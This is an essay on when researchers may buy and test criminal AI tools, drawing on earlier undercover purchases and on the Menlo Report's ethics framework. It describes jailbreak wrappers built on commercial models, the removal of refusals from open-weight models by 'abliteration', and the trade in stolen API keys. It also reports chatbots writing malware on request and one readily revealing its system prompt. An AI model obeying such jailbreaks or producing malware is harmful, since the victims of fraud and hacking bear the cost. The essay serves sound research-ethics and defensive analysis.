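# When researchers may buy, run and probe criminal AI tools

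## What criminal AI tools are and why researchers acquire them

A criminal AI tool is AI software or an AI service that people offer or use mainly to commit crimes. Many are chatbots that write malware, scam scripts or phishing messages (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Others forge documents, clone voices or make sexual images of people without their consent. Sellers advertise on hacking forums, in Telegram channels and, quite often, on ordinary websites that search engines find. The best-known brand, WormGPT, appeared in 2023. Its maker closed it that August, but other sellers have used the name since.

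Researchers acquire these tools because the advertisements are unreliable and the products are hard to judge without using them. But acquiring one can mean paying a criminal or asking an AI for working malware. Whether this is legal and ethical depends a good deal on the kind of product.

### What the sellers sell

Most criminal chatbots run on a language model built by a company such as Google or xAI. The seller gives the model a new name and interface, and attaches standing instructions, called a system prompt, to every request. This kind of service is called a wrapper, and the model behind it is the backend model. The instructions usually contain a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that makes a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse.

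The seller of Kriminal, a chatbot on the open web, told a cybercrime network that it was not a jailbreak of someone else's model. But ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* traced most of its answers to xAI's Grok, with Mistral and Llama models handling some specialist tasks. The security company Cato Networks had earlier found two chatbots running on Grok and on Mistral's Mixtral, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho surveyed the market at the end of 2025. They concluded that jailbreaks of commercial models dominated it, and they saw no genuinely home-grown criminal models. Forum users give much the same explanation as the researchers. In a discussion described by the security company ReliaQuest, they argued that a capable "AI hacker"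 would cost far more than most criminals can afford.

Some sellers avoid the AI companies' servers by using an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An open-weight model that has been altered or trained to rarely refuse requests is called uncensored. One way to create an uncensored model is to train it further on examples that contain no refusals. Another is abliteration, which finds the direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it. A tool released in late 2025 lets users abliterate a model with a single command.

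Counts of these models differ, mostly because they use different definitions. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had found 11,598, including compressed and merged copies and models that never had safeguards to remove. Neither figure is a count of criminal tools. Of 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found using or recommending uncensored models, it classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Researchers can download such a model from a public site without dealing with a criminal, which makes it much easier to study than a subscription from a forum.

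Another kind of criminal AI tool is stolen access to legitimate services. A stolen API key is a credential taken from an AI company's paying customer, and every query made with it is billed to that customer. Criminals also trade whole accounts and session cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) records a buyer offering between 50 cents and $35 for a cookie from Anthropic's Claude, depending on the subscription type and remaining quota.

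A wrapper may run on stolen keys, and its customers couldn't easily tell. Kriminal's code links to the pages where its operators top up their xAI credit, which suggests that they pay for those accounts. The code also lists Claude, but gives no sign of how they got access to it. If a tool uses stolen keys, a researcher's test query might be charged to a victim.

Image and voice tools form a separate trade. "Nudifying" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, often for free, and Ciancaglini and Sancho link them to sextortion and to a significant rise in computer-generated child sexual abuse material. Other sellers offer face swaps, cloned voices and fake selfies to get past banks' identity checks on new customers. Testing these tools differs from testing a chatbot because one successful test can produce an abusive image of a real person.

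Some products are scams, or close to it. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes many of the smaller brands as "scam-of-the-month" services on Telegram, set up to profit from the hype. Ciancaglini and Sancho found one operation using the WormGPT name that was seeking investors and claimed to have raised over $3 million, a figure they treat with suspicion. Other products work but do much less than advertised. *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, reports that analysts from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one "hacker AI". They found an open-weight Mistral model that had been instructed to act like an AI without limits and that paraphrased public articles on cybersecurity. The advertised port scanning and viruses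 that alter their own code did not exist.

### The market in 2026

Prices run from nothing to several hundred dollars a month. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported a talk in which Cynthia Kaiser of the anti-ransomware company Halcyon said that a stolen ChatGPT account costs as little as ten cents. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts ordinary subscriptions to criminal AI services at $20 to $50, while the Positive Technologies and ITMO analysts found general-purpose models on sale as hacking tools for $60 to $700. Rapid7 advises treating all such prices as indicative only, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them. The seller of one product, Luciferus, quotes two sets of prices for it. Researchers at the security company Sophos noticed Luciferus on a forum in August 2026, as Markovic (2026) reported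 in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*.

The table compares what five sellers claim about their models with what others have established. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, which Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo wrote for the security company Trend Micro, is about Xanthorox, the most expensive of these models.

| Tool | Asking price | What the seller says | What outsiders established |
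|---|---|---|---|
| Kriminal | Free to $99 a month | Not a jailbreak of another company's model | Runs mainly on Grok (ThreatDown) |
| Luciferus | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to $47.14 on its website | Proprietary model with 120 billion parameters | Possibly Alibaba's Qwen, with low confidence; it does answer a malware request (Markovic) |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Custom models on the seller's own servers | Used Google's models, as Google confirmed (Sancho and colleagues) |
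| MessiahGPT | 50 free queries, then from $8 a month | Trained from scratch with no ethical limits | Only that the service is live (Trellix) |
| APEX-AI | $100 a month | Finds security holes and writes code for hackers and card fraudsters | Nothing about how well it works (Trellix) |

Several other figures also come only from sellers, including the claim that a tool for defeating identity checks works 92% of the time. Kriminal's home page advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, which, even if true, is only about eight messages per user. Better numbers are rare, but Positive Technologies and ITMO examined a leaked service where about 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

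Researchers disagree about how much these tools matter to crime. Halcyon counted 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, and Trellix describes the services it found as commercial, maintained and in active use. But post counts measure talk and advertising. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels and found little real disruption. Criminals who used AI mostly used mainstream products. The three academics also point out that security vendors have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. That warning seems fair and applies to much of the evidence on this market. It is also a reason to test the tools as well as count advertisements.

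### Five things a researcher can do

Research on criminal AI tools can involve five separate acts: reading a forum, obtaining a tool, running it, probing it with harmful requests, and publishing the results. A project may stop after any of them, and researchers can learn something from each that they could not learn from the one before.

Reading forums, Telegram channels and sellers' websites gives researchers prices, complaints, the seller's reputation and some idea of demand. It is also the only one of the five that shows much about whether criminals like or use a product, which a laboratory test can't show. It rarely proves that the product works. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a study of forum posts, states that its researchers had not validated the capabilities that sellers claimed. Reading can also help identify a product's backend model. ThreatDown found the names of Kriminal's suppliers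 in code that the website sends to its visitors' browsers, and the Mistral model came to light through a leak. Where such evidence exists, buying a product only to identify its backend model is hard to justify.

Obtaining a tool also settles the more basic question of whether the product exists. The researcher may make a test purchase, which means buying an illicit good or service to study it or gather evidence rather than to use it. Or the seller may give out a free sample, known on forums as a voucher or vouch copy, to attract buyers or reviews. Free tiers and trial queries also let the researcher try a tool without paying a criminal. Obtaining a tool shows how easily other people could get it, too. SOCRadar, another security company, got into a WormGPT-branded chatbot within an hour, with no vetting, no technical knowledge and no obstacle except the fee.

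Running the tool with harmless input shows which advertised functions exist. Xanthorox had a switch for internet access, but Sancho and colleagues got an error message when they turned it on. At this stage, a researcher can also ask a chatbot what it is. Xanthorox identified itself as a Google Gemini Pro model and readily output its system prompt.

Answers like these are weak evidence on their own, because an operator can make a chatbot report anything, but they are much stronger when independent evidence supports them. In Kriminal's case, the code and the chatbot's answers both pointed to Grok, while only the code pointed to Claude. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* carefully maintains this distinction. For Xanthorox, the confirmation came from Google.

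Some sellers supply a program that runs on the customer's own machine rather than a website, so testing the tool means running a criminal's software. That calls for containment, the technical and procedural limits that keep a dangerous program or its output from reaching anyone outside the test.

Researchers probe a criminal AI tool by asking it for harmful output, which is the only way to learn whether its safeguards are really gone and whether the output is any good. Sophos asked Luciferus for a simple program for controlling someone else's computer remotely and got source code with an explanation in Russian. The researchers neither ran nor checked the code, so the test showed that the service complies but not whether its malware works. Sancho and colleagues went further with Xanthorox and judged the malicious code it wrote to be effective and ready for use. They also found that it lacked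 information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities and had no stolen data to offer. They did not ask it for phishing sites because, they say, the seller forbids them and closes the accounts of customers who try.

Publishing lets other people check the work and act on it. Trend Micro sent its findings to Google, which confirmed what the researchers could only infer, that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in breach of its policy. But publishing can also help sellers, because a report that a tool really does write malware can promote it to buyers, and the details may be enough for them to find it. Trellix reprinted whole advertisements, including the sellers' contact names and website addresses, and altered the addresses only so that nobody could click on them.

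### Who does the work, and whose rules apply

Security companies do most of the hands-on testing of named products. They have the staff and the forum accounts, and they also sell defences against what they find. The Xanthorox analysis, for example, recommends a Trend Micro filtering product. Academics have mostly read forums and catalogued models, as Hughes and colleagues and Lin and colleagues did, although Lin had also led a 2024 study of 212 malicious services in which university researchers obtained access to the tools. AI developers can see the trade in records of their own customers' queries, which is how Google could confirm what Trend Micro suspected. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test the developers' models for dangerous abilities. Journalists tend to investigate the people involved, and the reporter Brian Krebs named the maker of the first WormGPT.

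These groups answer to different rules. Criminal law binds all of them, but it varies by country and may cover having a tool as well as using it. Good motives do not always help, since under strict liability a person is liable whatever they knew or intended. Some laws and companies offer a safe harbour, a rule or promise that good-faith research within set limits will go unpunished.

Ethics reviewers assess whether a project could harm people, which even a lawful project can do. At universities, an ethics board does this review, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. Security companies and newsrooms usually have no equivalent.

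Researchers can easily overlook contracts with AI companies, because they may never have signed one. Google's policy prohibits using its models to create malware. When Sancho and colleagues asked Xanthorox for malicious code, the request very probably went to a Google model through someone else's account. It isn't clear whether the researchers broke a rule or only the seller did. Open-weight models also come with licences, and Lin and colleagues found that at least a quarter of the uncensored models behind the web applications they studied were being used in ways that violated their licences.

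Professional custom covers much of the rest. Careful companies work with lawyers beforehand to set rules of engagement, which are written limits on what staff may do when dealing with criminals. Outsiders seldom see these rules. Neither ThreatDown's account of Kriminal nor Trend Micro's account of Xanthorox mentions such rules or whether the researchers paid the seller.

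## Test purchases from spammers, account sellers, drug dealers and hackers

Researchers made test purchases from criminals well before anyone sold a criminal chatbot. They bought from spammers, sellers of fake Twitter accounts, and drug and gun sellers, and one team hired hackers. Some of them described their precautions in far more detail than the testers of Kriminal or Xanthorox have. They usually defended the purchases by saying that the payments were small and the knowledge was valuable. That is partly a factual claim, so it can be checked against what the studies paid and found.

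### Buying what spam advertises

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the inbox to the bank that took the customer's money. By then, spammers rarely sold anything themselves. They advertised for affiliate programmes, businesses that ran the online shops, handled payment, arranged delivery and typically paid the spammer 30–50% of each sale. The researchers collected nearly a billion spam links over three months in 2010 and traced the ones for medicines, replica luxury goods and software to 45 programmes.

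The team could do most of this without contacting a seller, since anyone can look up who registered a website's name and where its server is. But the merchant's bank appears only in the record of a card payment, so the team had to make purchases.

The researchers attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76 of the payments, and 56 settled, meaning that the money was transferred. All but seven of those orders arrived. Nearly half of the failed orders were with one programme, ZedCash, where the researchers suspected that their many orders had looked like fraud. They paid for each order with a new prepaid Visa card and connected through internet addresses near the delivery address, because the shops' fraud checks compare the two locations.

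Stefan Savage, one of the study's leaders, described how hard it was to find suitable cards in *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011), published in ;login:, a magazine for computer systems researchers. Ordinary gift cards didn't provide the number that identifies the merchant's bank. A supermarket's own-brand card did, but then new US reporting rules led most providers to stop allowing foreign payments. Savage gave up, but a student, Chris Kanich, kept phoning card issuers until one agreed to create cards on demand and hand over the full transaction records.

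Levchenko and colleagues dealt with the legal risk mainly through their choice of what to buy. The only medicines they bought were non-prescription, such as herbal and over-the-counter products. They bought software only if they already held a site licence for it, and they told the publisher what they were doing. They describe no similar rule for replica watches, which are harder to make lawful in this way. The researchers photographed and labelled the parcels and locked them away. They stored software on a secure drive, where they scanned it for viruses and compared it with other copies of the same product. Nobody used any of the goods, and the team scheduled all but a few demonstration lots for destruction.

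The university's ethics board declined to review the study because it did not involve human subjects. The researchers therefore decided for themselves whether it was right to give money to people who might be criminals, in what they call a subjective evaluation, with university lawyers and administrators looking on. They wrote that they had paid no programme more than $277, and that the value of understanding the trade vastly outweighed the harm such a sum could do. This may well be right, but the researchers who made that judgment also wanted to do the study.

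Savage told ;login: that getting the university's permission took at least a year of conversations, with questions like "Why can't you just use a purchase order?" The group had reason to be patient because of an earlier study, in which it had infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of the messages to lead to harmless copies of the criminals' sites. The researchers knew the FBI agents investigating Storm but had not told them about this stage. Other investigators traced one of the group's programs to the university and concluded that it might be working with the criminals. The group later heard that the papers for a raid on its machine room had been ready. It had also gone to the ethics board, with an apology, only after most of the work was done.

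Savage drew another lesson from the Storm study that applies to every purchase in this section. Speaking of the United States in 2011, he said lawyers can often tell a researcher that an action is clearly illegal, but nobody can certify that an action is legal. Lawyers can describe the risk and work out a legal theory for going ahead.

The purchases produced new evidence that spammers relied on a small number of banks. Only 13 banks handled the 76 authorised payments. When Levchenko and colleagues weighted the programmes by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled payment for over 95% of the goods. This estimate assumes that a programme uses the same bank for all its sites, which was true wherever the team checked, with two small exceptions. The researchers argued that banks were therefore the spammers' weak point. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar and a new server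 was almost as easy to get, but the researchers found no payment provider willing to open a working merchant account in under five days.

The researchers kept ordering for four months to see whether the banks changed. Many programmes kept theirs, and most of those that switched chose another bank already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. The three programmes that moved to it, RX-Promotion, GlavMed and Mailien, accounted for about 59% of the spam in the study, and all seem to have left their old bank around the same time in January 2011. The biggest programmes could therefore replace a bank, but they all moved to the same one, and a few more purchases were enough to find it. That fits the policy the researchers proposed, in which American card issuers would refuse certain payments to a list of banks, and investigators would keep the list current by making more undercover purchases.

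### Buying fake Twitter accounts

Several of the same people then studied a market that sells to spammers. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) covers 27 merchants who used software to register Twitter accounts in bulk. The researchers asked for Twitter's approval before they bought anything, according to Krebs on Security (2013). Over ten months they bought 121,027 accounts for just over $5,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *Buying 120000 Twitter Accounts Reveals New Way to Block Spam* (2013).

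Thomas and colleagues needed Twitter's permission because some merchants registered accounts only when an order came in, so the researchers' own orders would cause new abuse of the site. The merchants also sold accounts for Facebook, Google, Hotmail and Yahoo, but the researchers bought none of those because they could get permission only from Twitter.

The researchers followed rules they had agreed with Twitter and their universities. They never logged into an account or used one to post or follow anybody. Twitter checked whether the passwords worked, and the researchers examined personal data, such as internet addresses, only on Twitter's premises. They dealt with merchants only as much as a sale required and collected no personal information about them.

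The team's decision to leave the account passwords unchanged is harder to defend. Merchants resold about 6% of the accounts, typically within five days, so spammers apparently went on to use roughly 7,000 accounts that the researchers had paid for. The merchants might have sold those accounts to spammers anyway, and leaving the passwords alone let the researchers measure how often merchants cheat their customers. But Levchenko and colleagues had been more careful with their purchases, which they locked in a storeroom.

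From the accounts, the researchers learned what each merchant's registration software looked like from Twitter's side, such as how it made up names and how quickly it filled in the form. They used these patterns to find several million more fake accounts, and Twitter suspended an estimated 95% of all the accounts the 27 merchants had registered, including those already sold. Very few of the suspensions seem to have been mistakes, since only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement and 93% of those requests also came from fake accounts.

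Immediately afterwards, the researchers bought another 14,067 accounts, 90% of which were already suspended when they arrived. "All of the stock got suspended," one merchant told them. Two weeks later the figure had fallen to 54%, because merchants had registered new accounts. Prices had hardly changed. The wider trade has also lasted. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) covers more than 38,000 accounts for sale on 11 marketplaces.

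### Buying drugs and guns

With drugs and guns, simply having the goods can be a crime, so it matters much more who does the buying.

In *Buying drugs on a Darknet market*, Rhumorbarbe, Staehli and colleagues (2016) collected more than 48,000 listings from about 2,700 sellers on Evolution, an online market reachable only with special software. They then bought drugs from three sellers in Switzerland. The listings seemed accurate about the country of dispatch and how the drugs were hidden in the parcel, but the purity differed from what the sellers advertised. The cocaine's chemical make-up linked it to cocaine seized in western Switzerland.

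Nobody could have learned the last two things by reading listings. But three sellers are too few to show how often listings mislead. The abstract omits who authorised the purchases and what became of the drugs, which another laboratory would need to know before making similar purchases.

Researchers can sometimes get the same knowledge without buying anything. *How accurate are drug cryptomarket listings* (Barratt, Coomber and colleagues, 2024) analysed drugs that police had bought, and produced the largest set of its kind. Such tests matter because buyers who don't know what a drug contains may overdose. In work that Barratt also led, more than a third of the drugs bought in Australia from darknet markets contained something unexpected, as Zheng reported for RMIT University in *More than 1/3 illicit drugs sold on the dark web*.

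The gun purchases had the clearest authority. Three members of the US Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government, to find out whether private sellers online would sell guns to people barred from owning them. *Internet Firearm Sales* (2017) describes how GAO's own agents ran the tests under false identities. GAO first looked at similar tests by a gun-control group and learned that the group had broken no federal law. GAO wanted to demonstrate how illegal sales happen, so it decided to have its agents complete the purchases.

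GAO reported in November 2017 that under US federal law, a private seller may not knowingly sell a gun to a person barred from having one, but does not have to ask whether the buyer is barred. On ordinary websites, the agents therefore told sellers that they were barred, for instance by a felony conviction. None of their 72 attempts succeeded. In 56 cases the seller refused, either after hearing that the buyer was barred or because they would not ship a gun. In five more, websites froze the agents' accounts. The remaining 11 sellers appeared to be running scams, and the agents paid two of them and got nothing.

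On the dark web, agents bought guns in two of seven attempts. They received an AR-15 rifle with its serial number removed and an Uzi that the seller had advertised as fully automatic. In the other tests, sellers turned the agents away after they said they were barred from owning a gun. The agents did not disclose this on the dark web, so the results do not show that sellers there are less scrupulous. GAO treats all the results as illustrations only.

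Postal inspectors took the Uzi out of the mail and photographed it for GAO, which referred both purchases to law enforcement. A private researcher could not safely do the same. According to GAO, federal law in 2017 prohibited anyone from knowingly possessing a gun with its serial number removed, and GAO described no exception for people acting out of curiosity.

### Hiring hackers

Savage and some colleagues at San Diego later studied services as well as goods. *Hack for Hire* (Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2019) covers people who break into email accounts for a fee, usually $100 to $500. Customers name the target, so researchers can see how the hijackers work only by naming one themselves.

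The researchers invented the targets. Each had a name, a phone number, a website, a Gmail account filled with messages adapted from a public collection of old company emails, and a fictitious spouse or colleague whom a hijacker might impersonate. They used each target for only one contract so they could tell who was behind any attack. Posing as buyers, they approached 27 services and tried to hire them to break into 34 accounts.

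Breaking into somebody else's email account is illegal in most countries. In the United States, Mirian and colleagues wrote in 2019, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers it, and a customer who orders the break-in could be guilty of aiding and abetting or of conspiracy. They argued that the access in their study was authorised because the accounts were their own and Google, which ran them, had agreed. Google also gave written permission to create fake accounts, which its terms of service would otherwise forbid. Lawyers at the university and at Google knew about the plan before the study began. The ethics board again decided that this was not research on human subjects.

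Most of the services never attempted a hack. Ten never replied, nine refused the job, some despite advertising it, and three took or demanded money for nothing, including one whose website displayed a fake progress bar. Five services made real attempts, four of them by phishing. When a login failed because the account also needed a code from a text message, the better ones sent the target a new page that asked for the code. Five contracts succeeded, at final prices of $100 to $460.

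Three of the services logged into the accounts with the same automated method, so Google searched its own records for other logins of that kind. It found 372 accounts that these services had attacked in seven months of 2018. The accounts probably belonged to real people, and the true number may be higher, since Google could count only those who had typed a password into the fake page. That is still far fewer than the 12 million users a year who, according to the researchers, fall for off-the-shelf phishing kits. Mirian and colleagues concluded that hired hijackers were still a niche business and not a mass threat.

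Their precautions had one gap. A service that had taken payment in advance said that the text-message code was stopping it, and offered to break into the mobile phone company to intercept the code for more money. The researchers paid. They heard nothing more and saw no attempt to log in, so it was almost certainly a scam. But if the offer had been genuine, they would have paid for an attack on a real business rather than an invented victim, and Google's consent could not have covered it.

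### Buying a good and commissioning an act

When a researcher orders a herbal pill, the pill is already in a warehouse and any wrong involved in making it has already been done. The purchase gives the seller some money and perhaps some encouragement. By contrast, an account hijacker who accepts an order commits a new crime to fill it, against a person the customer chose.

In practice, it isn't always clear whether a test purchase buys something that already exists or causes something new. Some of the Twitter merchants made accounts to order. The people who mailed guns to GAO's agents probably broke federal law, and would not have mailed those parcels without the order. Whether the thing existed beforehand seems to matter less than whether the order leads to somebody being wronged without their agreement. Twitter agreed to the fake accounts, and Google agreed to the break-ins.

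Buying a subscription to a criminal AI service is at first like buying a finished good. The seller has already built the wrapper, and paying for a month's access does nothing to anyone else. But each prompt the customer then sends is a small commission, because the service produces the answer only on request.

Criminal AI tools make their output to order, which hardly matters when the prompt is harmless. A researcher who requests malware and locks it away has attacked nobody, though some laws may punish having it made. But if producing the output itself wrongs someone, as with a fake nude of a real person or a query charged to the owner of a stolen API key, the researcher has commissioned that wrong, however good the reasons. A service that carries out attacks, instead of just writing the code for them, is a hack-for-hire service that uses software in place of a human hacker. Testing it would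 likewise require invented victims, and the consent of every company whose systems it might touch.

That consent is also harder to get than it was for Mirian and colleagues, who knew from the start that they needed Google's. The buyer of a wrapper may learn whose model it uses only after paying. But harmless prompts may be enough to identify the backend model, as they very nearly were with Xanthorox, and the researcher can then stop and ask the developer for consent before requesting anything harmful.

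### Whether the payments were small and the knowledge valuable

The payments were small in dollars, but it is less clear whether they were small to the sellers. Thomas and colleagues estimated that their merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 in a year from Twitter accounts, so the $5,000 they spent was about 1% to 4% of the trade, which is quite a lot for a single customer. The spam programmes were much bigger businesses, some with lifetime revenues in the tens of millions of dollars, so $277 would have made no difference to them.

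Criminal AI brands seem to be about the size of the Twitter merchants, or smaller. One month of Xanthorox costs $300, more than Levchenko and colleagues paid any programme over their whole study. About 200 people had paid for the leaked service that Positive Technologies and ITMO examined, so one more subscriber would have increased its customer base by half a percent. Researchers therefore can't just reuse the $277 argument. They have to redo the calculation for each seller, and take into account that other researchers may be buying from the same one.

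The purchases are easier to justify by what they taught, at least when they revealed facts that nobody could get by reading, such as which banks the spammers used, how pure the cocaine was and how hijackers got around text-message codes. Disappointing purchases were useful too. Mirian and colleagues learned by paying and waiting how many of the advertised hijacking services were never delivered, and a test purchase that exposes a fake "hacker AI" would be useful for the same reason.

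But the findings led to action only when someone with the power to act was already involved. Twitter suspended the accounts and Google found the other targets, both using internal records that outside researchers don't have. Levchenko and colleagues had no such partner among the banks and ended with a proposal, which they expected to face significant political obstacles. Even Twitter's success was partly undone within two weeks. For an AI tool, the obvious partner is the backend model's developer, who can close the seller's account, though the seller may well open another.

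Besides the fee, a seller can gain publicity from a study. Thomas and colleagues printed the names and prices of all 27 merchants and listed which of them had resold accounts, so a spammer could have used the paper as a buyer's guide. Mirian and colleagues withheld the names of their services for this reason. A good result in a published test could be worth more to the seller of a criminal AI tool than the subscription fee.

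## The Menlo Report applied to an AI tool purchase

The researchers who ordered herbal pills from spammers had to decide for themselves whether it was right. At the same time, a group of computer scientists, lawyers and US officials was drafting principles for such decisions, which became *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012). The US Department of Homeland Security funded it. The report is short and general, and it predates criminal chatbots, but security researchers still start from it.

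### The botnet studies behind it

In January 2009, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took over Torpig, which, like Storm, was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They found two unregistered domain names that the infected computers would later contact, registered them before the criminals did and put their own control servers there. Stolen data then flowed to the university until the criminals regained control ten days later. By then the researchers had more than 70 gigabytes, including login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial and commercial institutions.

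*Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally, 2013), the companion to the Menlo Report, describes how the Torpig team justified its research. The team's two rules were to minimize harm to the victims and to collect enough information to get them warned. It passed the data to internet providers and US authorities, but did not try to disable the infected machines, in case that had side effects. Neither rule addressed whether the victims would have agreed to the research.

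In March 2009, the BBC technology programme Click came closer to a test purchase when its staff found a botnet through internet chat rooms and paid to use it. They sent thousands of spam messages to email accounts they had set up themselves, and attacked a website with permission. Then they left messages on the infected computers and shut the botnet down. A British law firm said this had probably broken the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's hacking law. The BBC replied that it had not intended to break any law and that there was a "powerful public interest" in showing how easily anyone could get such a tool.

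The BBC chose its targets carefully, but the computers it sent from belonged to strangers. The account behind a stolen API key also belongs to a stranger.

Finn and Shilton (2023) interviewed 11 of the people involved in the Menlo Report and write in *Ethics governance development* that no single scandal led to it. The group was more worried that researchers would copy one another. One member recalled researchers reading about somebody's methods and concluding, "if he did this, we can use this approach too."

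### Four principles and a different question

*The Menlo Report* applies three principles from the *Belmont Report* to computing research and adds a fourth. A US commission wrote the *Belmont Report* in 1979 after medical scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis.

Respect for persons means that people take part in research voluntarily, knowing what it involves. Researchers usually apply this principle through informed consent. The Menlo group extended the principle to people whom the research affects but does not target, and to the computer systems they depend on.

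Beneficence means avoiding harm and achieving the best balance of benefit over harm. Researchers apply it by assessing the risks and benefits for everyone affected and planning how to respond if something goes wrong.

Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. Researchers should not choose people to study merely because they are convenient, or place those burdens on people who get nothing in return.

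The fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, requires researchers to find out which laws and contracts apply, be open about their methods and answer for what they do. Finn and Shilton describe this principle as a compromise between members who thought the law already protected people well enough and others who wanted computing research to follow the rules for research on human subjects.

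The group also wanted to change those rules. The Common Rule, the US regulation built on the Belmont Report, protects human subjects. In the wording the group quoted in 2012, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains either data, by intervening or interacting with the person, or identifiable private information. A study of spam or software can easily fall outside this definition. The ethics board in San Diego thought the spam purchases did, but another university's board later thought a study of criminal AI services fell within it.

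The Menlo group proposed asking whether research has "human-harming potential", whoever or whatever its subject is. A team that buys access to a criminal chatbot through an automated checkout may never communicate with a person. But a query charged to a stranger can harm that stranger, and working malware can harm people if it gets loose. By this test, the purchase needs an ethical review even if no human subject is involved.

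### Consent and deception

A team can't really make an undercover purchase with the seller's consent. A seller who knows that the customer is a researcher may refuse the sale or provide something better than usual. *The Menlo Report* lists four conditions under which US rules, as they stood in August 2012, let an ethics board waive informed consent:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
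2. The waiver will not adversely affect their rights and welfare.
3. Researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver.
4. Where appropriate, the subjects receive relevant information afterwards.

The group also said that research on crime often involves deception or secrecy, so requests to waive both consent and the later explanation may be relatively common. These requests must still meet the same conditions.

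The third condition, that getting consent be impracticable, is easy to meet for the seller of a criminal chatbot. Bailey and colleagues warn in the companion that "impracticable" has to mean more than inconvenient, but here asking for consent could spoil the result. Under the fourth condition, a board could reasonably decide that giving the seller an explanation would be inappropriate if it helped the seller avoid detection.

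The first condition is harder to apply. If the findings lead an AI developer to close the seller's accounts, the seller loses income, and if they lead the police to the seller, the loss may be much greater. The Menlo group did not settle whether such losses count towards the risk. A researcher could name the wrong person, which is a reason to count them, although it seems odd to protect criminal income. A team that studies only the product and records nothing about who sells it mostly avoids the problem, but has less to give the police.

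### A month's access to a malware-writing chatbot

Suppose a university team wants to pay $100 for a month's access to a chatbot advertised on Telegram as a malware writer. The team plans to start with harmless questions that may identify the backend model. It will then request a fixed number of malicious programs, assess whether they would work, and publish the results. At first, the team doesn't know whose model produces the answers or who pays for the queries.

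The Menlo method begins with a list of stakeholders, meaning everyone who might affect the research or be affected by it. Bailey and colleagues divide them into key stakeholders, who can strongly influence the outcome; primary stakeholders, who ultimately feel the effects; and secondary stakeholders, who are intermediaries. They also suggest listing criminals separately. In this case, the team and the seller are key stakeholders, the malware's victims and the seller's other customers are primary, and the backend developer is secondary. The other customers belong on the list of criminals.

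The first task is to identify stakeholders, and mistakes here affect every later step. The stakeholder a team could most easily miss is the owner of a stolen account. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) focuses on this task and gives worked examples from one laboratory's papers.

The table applies the Menlo questions to the example. "Disclosure" means what the team tells each party, and when.

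| Stakeholder | Possible harm | Possible benefit | Mitigation | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Loss of accounts, income or liberty | The fee, and publicity if the tool tests well | Buy one month only; record nothing about the person | None before publication, and probably none after |
| Other buyers | Loss of a service they paid for | A published test that works as a buyer's guide | Withhold the product's name and any ranking | None |
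| Victims of malware | More attacks, if the fee or the findings help criminals | Better detection and warnings | Lock up the samples; publish no working code | Through security companies and public advice |
| Backend developer | Computing costs and breaches of its terms | Knowledge of how the seller evades its safeguards | Ask permission once harmless questions point to its model | Full findings before publication |
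| Account holder, if the key is stolen | Charges for the team's queries | Discovery of the theft | Stop at the first sign of a stolen key; offer to repay | Through the developer, which can trace the account |
| Police | A confused or spoiled investigation | Evidence and a better picture of the market | Make contact through the university's lawyers | The plan beforehand, any evidence afterwards |
| The team | Prosecution, retaliation, infected computers | A publication | Take legal advice; let junior members refuse | Methods, payment and ethical reasoning, in the paper |

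#### Questions the principles settle

Under *The Menlo Report*, researchers weigh the risks to individuals against the benefits to society, not the benefits to themselves. The team therefore can't count its own publication as a benefit when deciding whether to buy the tool. A security company likewise would not be able to count the customers it hopes to attract with its findings.

The reason for the purchase also matters. In the companion, Bailey and colleagues ask whether other data would be enough and whether researchers could get the same results in an isolated environment. A downloaded uncensored model could show the team whether AI can write malware, but not what this seller's customers receive.

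Querying a chatbot that runs on a stolen key can also harm the account holder. In *A Refined Ethical Impact Assessment Tool and a Case Study*, Bailey, Kenneally and Dittrich say that researchers should expose users to no more harm than they would face without the research. The researchers who altered messages in the Storm botnet, in the study that Savage looked back on, could argue that they met this standard because the same people would have received the same spam anyway. A team querying the chatbot can't make that argument, because its queries add charges that the account holder wouldn't otherwise face.

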